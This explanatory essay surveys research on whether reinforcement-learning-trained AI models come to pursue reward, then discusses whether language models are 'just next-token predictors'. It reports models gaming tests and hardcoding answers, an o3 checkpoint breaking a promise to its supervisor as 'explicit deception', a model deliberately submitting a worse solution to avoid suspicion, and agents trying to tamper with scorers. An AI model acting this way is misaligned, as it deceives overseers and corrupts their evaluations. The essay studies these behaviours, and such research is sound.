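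The hosts raised Turner's objection with Cohen that a trained policy might be more like a dog bred from the best performer in each litter than a dog that wants treats. The bred dog need not know or care what the breeder selected for. Cohen replied that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what to do, and it can then interfere with that observation. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

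The first answer doesn't seem sufficient. A doctor who treats a thermometer reading as evidence about a patient knows that cold water would lower the reading, but she has no reason to use it, because she wants the patient to recover. An agent could likewise discover that its reward depends on what the camera sees and continue to care about the world. The agent can learn from the paper test what determines its reward, but this changes its plans only if it was already pursuing reward. The six assumptions seem to include that pursuit from the start, since they describe the agent as planning rationally for reward, and Turner disputes that premise.

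The second answer is better, because as tasks become more varied and unfamiliar, habits help less and a system gains more by working out what each task rewards. Cohen also thinks that training will avoid evolution's failure to produce people who care about replication. Evolution could not test human drives against sperm banks before sperm banks existed. A training process with a good model of the world could simulate situations in which pursuing a substitute goal would not maximize reward, and correct the policy in advance. This would work only for situations that the model can predict accurately, but it would remove many of the substitutes that currently survive training.

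He adds that an agent which has seen a star only at the right-hand end of a level should try one hypothesis when the star moves and switch to another if no reward arrives. He concedes that it can't do so if it sees no rewards after training, which is true of many deployed systems.

### Models that already know about reward

Turner's 2022 prediction relied partly on the idea that systems learn about reward only after they have come to care about other things. He has dropped this argument for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text during *pretraining*, and some of that text is about reinforcement learning. The model may therefore already have thoughts about reward, such as a tendency to consider what a grader would accept. If those thoughts help it get a high score, the updates will strengthen them.

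Turner gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he thought in 2022. Pretraining might teach a model the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and the model might act it out once it identifies itself as a clever AI. He also thinks it is much easier than he expected to give language models particular priorities, and reward could be one of them. People could instruct a model to prioritize reward. They could also have a model complete tasks under that instruction, then train it on the results with the instruction removed.

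He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't *spontaneously* produce a reward optimizer. He says he would be proven wrong if researchers published a system that, across diverse tasks, chose getting a higher reward signal without doing the task over doing the task without getting the signal more than 70% of the time. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by deceiving whoever assigns the reward, and its behavior would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. A second prediction also requires evidence that stereotypes about AI didn't cause the behavior, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

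These conditions are strict enough to exclude a model that thought about its grader in every task but never touched the reward signal. Such a model could still behave very differently from one that cared about the tasks.

What a model can do before reinforcement learning also affects which motives training can strengthen. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. If so, two models given the same rewards could end up with different motives because their pretraining differed.

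### How varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, presents a small mathematical model of how thoughts about reward could go from rare to dominant. It defines a reward-seeker as a system that habitually reasons about wanting reward, for its own sake or as a means to something else, and acts accordingly. This definition is much looser than Turner's, since a system that meets it might never choose reward over the task.

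The toy model sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't:

expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l, the *local skill*, is the average reward of all other attempts. Each is the sigmoid of a trainable number, so it stays between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is the same function that turned a logit into a probability in the two-action network.

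As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from the essay, let p be 0.01, s be 0.8 and l be 0.3. Reward-seeking is rare but works much better. The slope of expected reward with respect to p's logit is

p(1 − p)(s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

and with respect to the local skill's logit it is

(1 − p) · l(1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21.

With equal learning rates, training therefore initially pushes the local skill up about 42 times as hard as reward-seeking, because 99% of attempts exercise the local skill. By the time the local skill has caught up with reward-seeking at 0.8, p has risen only from 1% to about 1.02%, and reward-seeking no longer has an advantage.

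Now suppose there are many such environments, and reward-seeking transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. Every environment then pushes on the same p, but each local skill gets a push from only one. With s held at 0.8, the race goes like this:

| Environments | Initial push on reward-seeking | Initial push on each local skill | What happens to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.21 | About 1.02% when local skills reach 0.8 |
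| 10 | 0.05 | 0.21 | About 1.3% when local skills reach 0.8 |
| 42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Over 10% when local skills reach 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 | Passes 50% while local skills are below 0.5 |

If p started at 0.001 instead, matching the initial push would take about 420 environments. The essay likewise finds that reward-seeking needs more environments to win when its starting probability is lower, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

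The illustration depends heavily on local skills not transferring. If practice in one environment improved the local skill in each of the others by just 1% as much, matching the initial push would take 72 environments. At 5%, no number would be enough. In the essay's own simulations, which follow training to the end in varied environments, reward-seeking increased with diversity under a weaker condition. It only had to give an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as local skills.

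Reward-seeking also needs to either start with some advantage or improve faster than other skills. An initial advantage might come from working out what a program that checks code will test. The essay calls faster improvement a difference in learnability. If reward-seeking has neither, adding environments only gives training more ways to strengthen other skills.

The essay assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that transfers between environments add up, and that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task. It calls these assumptions unrealistic. The last one probably makes reward-seeking look harder to learn than it is, because a model that thinks about its grader still uses its ordinary programming skill. One commenter wanted the toy model to account for how hard each skill is to learn, since learning to think about reward helps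 little if success in each environment still depends on skills specific to that environment. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well and has nothing to do with reward, so the mathematics could equally describe the spread of a harmless general ability.

The toy model formalizes the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought go along with high reward, but it also leaves open which motive training would favor. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a desire for reward, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all produce high-scoring behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward a natural candidate because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but argues that the same is true of similar goals. One such goal, described in Redwood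 Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, is high reinforcement of each individual action rather than high reward for the whole episode. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that that model omits how an AI's own reflection affects its motives.

*Physics of RL* argues that existing training runs are unlikely to settle whether the toy model is right, because too many things vary in them at once. It proposes experiments on small language models in which researchers can control the important quantities. They would build tasks where thinking about reward helps, train a model to think about reward occasionally, and measure how far the habit spreads to tasks outside its training. They would then add environments and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting probability.

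## Do current models pursue their reward?

Researchers have also looked for reward-seeking in the large language models that AI companies train, where they have much less control over the variables. High scores don't show whether a model is seeking reward, because a model whose goal is to do a programming task well and a model whose goal is its grader's approval will write much the same code as long as the grader rewards good code.

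Models sometimes pass tests in ways nobody intended, for example by writing a program that just contains the expected answers. The technical name is *specification gaming*, though most people call it *reward hacking*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models did it in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the behavior as exploiting gaps in an evaluation system to get a high score without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures but describes a model that seeks to optimize its score instead of fulfilling the task's goal. The rates can't support that claim about what the model seeks. A model might hardcode answers because it wants a high score, because training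 strengthened the habit, or because it takes "make the tests pass" to be the whole task.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a model's motive by changing what it believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the program that assigns rewards in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. On this definition, a model can seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. It also need not reason about reward in words, although the reward-seekers in *Physics of RL* do.

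To change a model's beliefs, the researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*. In this method, a language model writes thousands of memos, news articles and style guides that take a false claim for granted, and researchers then train the model under study on them, much as in pretraining. The claims here were about harmless matters of Python style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes. In one invented transcript of a staff meeting, OpenAI's leadership treats double quotes as a commitment that reflects the company's values. The documents describe what somebody prefers but never how AI models behave, because the model could otherwise copy behavior it had read about.

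Stating the preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a model would probably treat something so odd as false, or identify the prompt as a test and do what the tester seemed to want.

Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about one party at a time, which didn't work. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model might start using double quotes after learning that its grader likes them because it supposes that users like them too. So they gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measurement compares the two copies:

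Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as double quotes, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the other party. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of answers that contain double quotes, measured in the copy that learned that the grader wants them and the other party doesn't. The logit of a rate R is ln(R / (1 − R)), the inverse of the formula that turned a logit into a probability in the two-action network.

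Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. Then Δ is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and a negative Δ means the reverse. A model that ignored both preferences would score 0. Logits are useful here because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, so the two changes count about equally in Δ.

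### Testing the test

This method would be useless if it identified the grader as the target of every model. To test it on models with known targets, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users, and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. For each version, they instructed gpt-oss-120b to act for that party in a workspace full of conflicting requests and kept only the attempts in which it complied. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the party looked like its own goal, and trained it on the rewritten attempts.

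On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified every time whether a model had been trained to please the grader or users. For example, the rate at which the grader-pleasing model built lists in one compact expression rather than with a loop changed by 81 percentage points when the grader and users swapped preferences. The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

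Højmark and colleagues blame that model rather than the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader before they trained it and learned to please users less thoroughly than it learned the other two roles. Their explanation is plausible, since the training did shift the model towards users. But it suggests that a change in Δ between two versions of a model is more reliable than the sign of a single Δ. They also concede that such light training may instill only surface patterns, so the method might work on these models but fail on one that had come to seek reward over a long training run.

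### From early to late in o3's training

They next applied the method to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. They used four *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two ways of assigning the preferences. The fourth party was EU law, which has little relevance to a programming model.

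Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and every other party widened in the grader's favor from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about people's preferences in general.

The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, Højmark and colleagues put the probability that it had grown at only 17%. They don't know why the results differed.

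They considered several other explanations for the trend. One was better recall, since the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents more often in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The average gap still grew when they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. But on the ten sets of tasks they had added to their original four, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check is weaker than it looks.

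Another possibility is that a grader has more to do with programming than a company's leadership does, so a model that is better at programming is more likely to consider the grader. Højmark and colleagues say the best test would be to set the grader against Python's official style guide, which they haven't done. They think this explanation is less likely because the trend also appeared where the coding was part of a moral conflict, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor. Still, on the original four sets of tasks, the grader's preferences appeared in the checkpoints' reasoning far more often than anyone else's, which almost never appeared. The model could have weighed the parties and chosen the grader, or it could have considered only the grader.

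### A promise to the supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on honesty, which matters more than the choice of quotation marks. In one task, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish some code. To get permission, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the code. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

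| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, it wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint kept its word. Its plan was to make the promise and break it, and it added, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

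The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so that rate isn't evidence that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. Both of its copies had trained on documents in which somebody demanded honesty, but the demand made a large difference only when it came from the grader. That seems to me the most telling comparison in the experiment, and it is hard to explain if the documents merely made honesty more salient. Salience probably does explain why both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original had.

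The result was similar in a second task, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Only the late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

This evidence comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety training weakened the tendency or taught the model which answers its graders score highly. It also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because both kinds of model behave alike while a grader is present.

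### Models that learned to cheat

Cheating alone is poor evidence of a motive, but the method can be used to test whether models that have learned to cheat also care more about their grader. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Both models had learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing tests.

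The version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat followed the grader far more closely than the original did. When choosing between compact expressions and loops in short Python tasks, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized its training more than Kimi had.

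A habit of editing test files would not obviously explain why the models also changed how they write loops to suit a grader. The result therefore suggests that training on exploitable tasks can strengthen a more general tendency. But a model could also cheat without having this tendency, if it learned one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and applied it without reasoning about a grader.

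### Newer models that recognize tests

The o3 checkpoints never went through safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested a newer model that did, gpt-5.5, but only by stating the parties' preferences in the prompt. When they put the preferences in the user's message, the model's style moved towards the grader's preference by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. When they added a short label encouraging the model to think about whether it was being tested, the shifts became −9 and −5, slightly away from it.

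Some gpt-5.5 transcripts raised the possibility that the grader's stated preference was a trap. A model that avoids that preference because it expects the test to reward doing so may be seeking reward very well, but the measurement would count it as not seeking reward at all. Prompting also failed to rank the o3 checkpoints, and the early one often showed the larger gap. One reason may be that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general.

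peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a similar sensitivity in a model from the AI company Anthropic. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as very tentative, having done it in a couple of days. A model that wanted a good score from whoever was watching would respond to the line in this way, but so would a model that took the line as a hint that shortcuts weren't allowed.

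This problem will probably get worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Implanting beliefs in a model avoids putting an obvious cue in the prompt, but a model might one day recognize that the beliefs were planted. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 outputs for doubts of this kind and found one, in which a model wondered whether what it knew about grading was a red herring. They note that such a search can find only doubts that a model puts into words.

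### Signs of the grader inside Claude

Developers can also check a network's internal activity for signs that the model is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *system card* (its report on pre-release tests) for Claude Opus 4.8. According to the card, a monitor of the network's activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

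Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one network but have different safeguards, contains a more detailed study. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a network's activity in words, at 50 random points in the model's text from each training attempt. Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Anthropic called the awareness nominal if the model apparently just registered that a grader existed, and exploitative if it was considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

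The tool sometimes makes things up, so Anthropic checked its descriptions by comparing the network's activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with its activity on longer versions that mentioned grading. The differences gave directions in the network's activity that should correspond to awareness of a grader. Activity during attempts that Claude had judged to be grader-aware lined up more closely with these directions.

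Grader awareness was most common in coding environments where Anthropic thought a model could exploit its grader, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Nominal and exploitative awareness both became more common during training, though nominal awareness increased more. Neither was often visible in the model's text.

Anthropic then suppressed these directions while the model worked on such tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, to draw attention to its good conduct, and to say that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward. Anthropic had the impression that the content of the model's solutions changed little, but didn't measure this.

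This is evidence for both parts of Højmark and colleagues' definition, since the network represented a grader and that representation influenced its behavior. However, it mostly affected presentation, and the study did not test cases where satisfying the grader conflicted with helping the user. A person who writes more neatly for an examiner may still be trying to answer the question.

The effect may also be partly specific to training. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff's everyday use of the model. When it rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the model's presentation habits became less frequent, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else must contribute to those habits. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released. It doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's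 alignment, but it recommends monitoring grader awareness, because too much could affect how behavior in training carries over to use.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Because language models cheat so often, people have asked Turner whether reward is the optimization target after all. He replied in a later essay that the term "reward hacking" has covered two different behaviors since Amodei and others defined it in 2016. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner says that the other behavior, specification gaming, accounts for almost everything people have observed, and that his 2022 essay wasn't about it. He admits that before he remembered this, he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong.

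The distinction is clear for a program with hardcoded answers, because it leaves the grading process alone. It is much less clear for Redwood's models, which edited tests that helped determine their reward. Editing those tests interferes with grading, but it is also just an unintended way to get a solution accepted.

Turner's evidence on whether models optimize for reward itself comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic tried to nudge Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Turner reports that it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, and takes this as support for his prediction that systems don't care to tamper with their reward. Højmark and colleagues cite the same experiment when they warn that a reward-seeker might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the reward process. The rarity of tampering favors Turner, but a model might also leave its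 reward function alone because tampering didn't occur to it or because it thought tampering was forbidden. The experiment also used a model that is now old.

Turner also warns against taking mentions of reward in a model's chain of thought literally. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in its training data. It may also want reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake. He says nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took a certain action.

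The o3 experiment narrows these options somewhat. If "reward" were only shorthand for doing well by the user, a model shouldn't have sided with the grader after learning that the user wanted the opposite. Imitation can't fully explain the trend either, because the early and late checkpoints had the same pretraining and had presumably learned the same stereotypes about AI, though reinforcement learning might have strengthened a stereotype that was already there. The experiment can't distinguish a desire for reward as a means from a desire for reward itself, which is the possibility Turner's 2022 essay argued against.

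### Turner's conditions and the 2026 evidence

Turner's forecast gives a more definite standard. It would be wrong if standard reinforcement learning produced a system that tried to influence its reward signal and that, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

The late o3 checkpoint's 87% is above 70%, but it doesn't show a preference for reward over the task. The copy that broke its promise so often had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, so breaking the promise let it both finish the task and get the reward. The coding-style tests also don't present Turner's choice, since the code can work with either kind of quotation mark.

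The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty comes closer to pursuing reward. To finish the task, it had to break its promise and give up the reward, and it avoided breaking the promise 91% of the time. But keeping a promise is also honest, and the early checkpoint's copy, trained on the same documents, avoided breaking it 76% of the time, so reward-seeking isn't the only possible explanation.

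Another test by Højmark and colleagues separates the user's request from the reward more cleanly. A user asks for an odd number, but a block of data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. In one of their examples, a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number, satisfying the grader instead of the user. But this is a single trivial task, and Turner asks for a reliable preference for reward across many.

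The origin of the behavior is less of a problem. OpenAI trained o3 with ordinary reinforcement learning, as far as anyone has reported, and the tendency grew during that training. The later documents described the grader's preferences to the model but contained no instructions to obey them and no examples of other models obeying.

Attempts to influence the reward signal are harder to find in these experiments. On some tests, the o3 checkpoints looked for and read their grading scripts in up to a third of attempts, but reading a script doesn't change the score it gives. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, after gaining unauthorized access to a test's answers, deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This looks like an attempt to deceive a grader, but it is a single anecdote.

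METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for taking part was to learn how their test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This is the closest match to Turner's condition about the signal, but it comes from one incident in one kind of test.

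None of these results meets all of Turner's conditions, so they do not refute his forecast. They are further from refuting his stricter forecast, which would also require ruling out stereotypes about AI as the cause, because all of these models were pretrained on text that discusses AI.

It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that the models aren't reward-seeking. A reward optimizer in Turner's sense need not represent reward at all, while Højmark and colleagues require a representation of the grader but not a willingness to give up the task. A system can therefore pass either test and fail the other:

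| System | Reward-seeking? | Reward optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes working code in whatever style it believes the grader prefers | Yes | No, if it wouldn't give up the task for reward |
| Disables difficult tests out of habit, whatever it believes about the grader | No | Yes, if it reliably does this instead of doing the task unrewarded |
| Works out how the computer records its score and alters the record instead of doing the task | Yes | Yes, if it reliably makes this choice |

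(Turner's forecast is narrower than his definition. The system that disables tests out of habit might fit the definition, but it would count towards the forecast only if disabling tests qualified as influencing the signal.)

Turner's forecast could thus remain correct for years while models became steadily more willing to satisfy their graders against everyone else's wishes. To deceive its supervisor, the late o3 checkpoint only had to predict that the grader would reward the finished code and ignore the broken promise. It didn't have to tamper with its reward or prefer reward to finishing the task.

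## Is a language model trying to predict the next token?

Before OpenAI rewarded o3 for solving problems, it trained the underlying network to predict text, as developers do with nearly all large language models. People often conclude from this that such a model is "just a next-token predictor". This can mean that the model was trained to predict the next token or that it is trying to predict it.

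A *token* is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of existing text and gives every possible token a probability of coming next. Its loss at that point is

−log p(next token)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really does come next. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the example of "Once upon a time", after which "there" is very likely. If "there" does come next, a network that gave it a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 (using natural logarithms), and a network that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Gradient descent lowers the average of these losses over an enormous amount of text.

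The formula penalizes overconfidence, and the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose "there" comes next 80% of the time and "a" comes next otherwise. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.93, because the loss is so large when "a" comes next.

Chat models get further training after pretraining. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes instruction tuning, which uses curated pairs of instructions and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses rewards derived from people's preferences. Both change the parameters that pretraining set, rather than adding a filter on top of an unchanged predictor. Next-token loss is only one of the objectives used to train a chat model.

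### Three claims in one phrase

"It's a next-token predictor" can mean that engineers trained the model to predict tokens, that the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, or that the model aims to predict well. Only the third meaning is about the objective the model pursues, so it needs evidence of what the model steers towards.

The form of a language model's output, a probability for each possible next token, is weak evidence about whether the model is trying to predict that token. The Sokoban network also outputs probabilities, one for each move, and it forms plans and acts on them.

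The word "predict" fits a chat model less well than a pretrained one. If 30% of people online answer a math question correctly and everyone else makes the same mistake, a well-trained predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. Reinforcement learning on correct answers might then raise this to 0.95. The network would now be much worse at forecasting what people write, with its average loss on this question rising from 0.61 to 2.11. The 0.95 is the probability that the system will write that answer and no longer estimates anything in the training text.

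### What steering towards low loss would look like

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, considers what we should expect from an agent that valued predicting text correctly. It would try to make text easier to predict, for instance by writing predictable text itself. It would also try to get better at predicting and to stop people from shutting it down.

A predictor's own predictions can sometimes make its task easier. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth. A forum's topic page on *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019) among its readings.

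Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If it publishes 50%, customers wait, and the bank fails half the time. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average loss is 0.69 for the first and only 0.06 for the second. A system that pursued low loss and could predict how customers would react would publish 99%.

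Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this kind of steering, because the text is fixed in advance and the network's predictions can't make later text any easier to predict. *Simulators* gives the example of the sentence "The answer is a question", which provides several exercises. In one, the network is given "The answer" and has to predict "is". Whatever it predicts, the next exercise is to predict "a" from "The answer is".

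Pretraining even penalizes a preference for easy text if the preference affects the network's predictions. Suppose many stories reach a point where a character either recites the alphabet or reads out ten random digits, equally often. The letters add almost nothing to the loss, while the digits add at least 2.30 each on average, or 23 in total. A network that favored easy text might give the alphabet a probability of 0.9. This wouldn't change which stories come up in training, so it would only raise the network's average loss at that point from 0.69 to 1.20.

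A network could still have such a preference. If it predicted as accurately as it could in training and steered towards easy text only when writing text itself, it would have the same pretraining loss as a network that never steers, just as an agent that wants red things earns the same reward as one that wants doors. But nothing in pretraining favors this network over the simpler one that never steers. To look for the preference, one could have a pretrained model continue the story many times and check whether the alphabet comes up more than half the time.

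Reinforcement learning removes part of this protection because the model writes the text itself, so its early tokens affect later ones. But the model is now scored by reward, so training would favor steering towards reward rather than predictable text.

### The case for "just"

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes perhaps the best case for emphasizing prediction. If someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that, in an important sense, we have asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The same is true if we ask where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model does the same thing in both cases, producing likely words, even though one answer is a fact about the world and the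 other a fact about a novel.

He argues that knowing which words follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing which country is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that they know *that twinkle twinkle little*.

Shanahan also compares a person, Bob, with a simple question-answering program. When Bob says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he knows that someone asked him, and he wants to inform them. The program doesn't know that anyone is asking, so it can't intend to tell them anything.

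Shanahan doesn't think fine-tuning changes much. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a", about an imaginary politician, with a compliment or an insult. After RLHF it might write "a well-known politician". Shanahan says we are now asking which words are likely to come next, among those that users and raters would most approve of. To support his view, he imagines raters training a model from scratch, starting from random tokens. An immense number of raters, given an immense amount of time, would eventually produce something much like an ordinary language model. He concludes that the finished product matters more than how people made it.

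This last point seems right, but it weakens his case. If the product matters more than the process, we can't infer what a model does from its having been trained with a prediction loss. "Words that raters would approve of" also adds a second criterion, and the original description explains less as that criterion determines more of the output.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies that he meant "just" in a reductionist way. He was giving advice about when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he thinks they become more appropriate as engineers give a model cameras, tools or a body.

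Keshet (2026) goes further in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that language models are fully characterized by probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, and that picking randomly from those probabilities isn't choosing. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which probably does require more than steering. The argument wouldn't show that language models lack goals of any kind, because the same description fits the Sokoban network. A system may still compute its outputs by planning even if a table of inputs and outputs describes its behavior completely.

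### Counting characters

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues that the claim that a language model is "just" predicting the next token confuses levels of optimization. An AI company seeking profit uses a training algorithm that lowers prediction loss, and that algorithm produces a network with its own ways of representing things and working them out. "Predict the next token" describes the algorithm's criterion, but the network's computation need not resemble someone wondering which token comes next. Similarly, evolution favored reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic.

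His main evidence is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Some documents start a new line whenever the next word would go past a fixed width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of numbers that represent tokens.

In one example, lines can hold up to 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line. To get both cases right, the model has to retrieve the element's name, count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare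 the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the network represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve, which lies mostly in six dimensions of its internal activity. The curve uses far fewer dimensions than giving each of 150 possible counts its own, and it keeps nearby counts more distinct than a straight line would. Parts of the network then rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, which produces a strong signal when the line is almost full.

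They tested this by altering the network's activity. Erasing the activity representing the count made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing that activity with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar helix-like curve in another model before any fine-tuning on line breaks, which suggests that ordinary pretraining is enough to produce one.

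Predicting a token can involve much more than knowing which tokens tend to occur together. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 post that takes up Alexander's argument, adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose doctors who don't understand a new disease record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. They only have to write down what happened, but a network needs something like a theory of the disease to predict "fever" reliably from the rest of the record.

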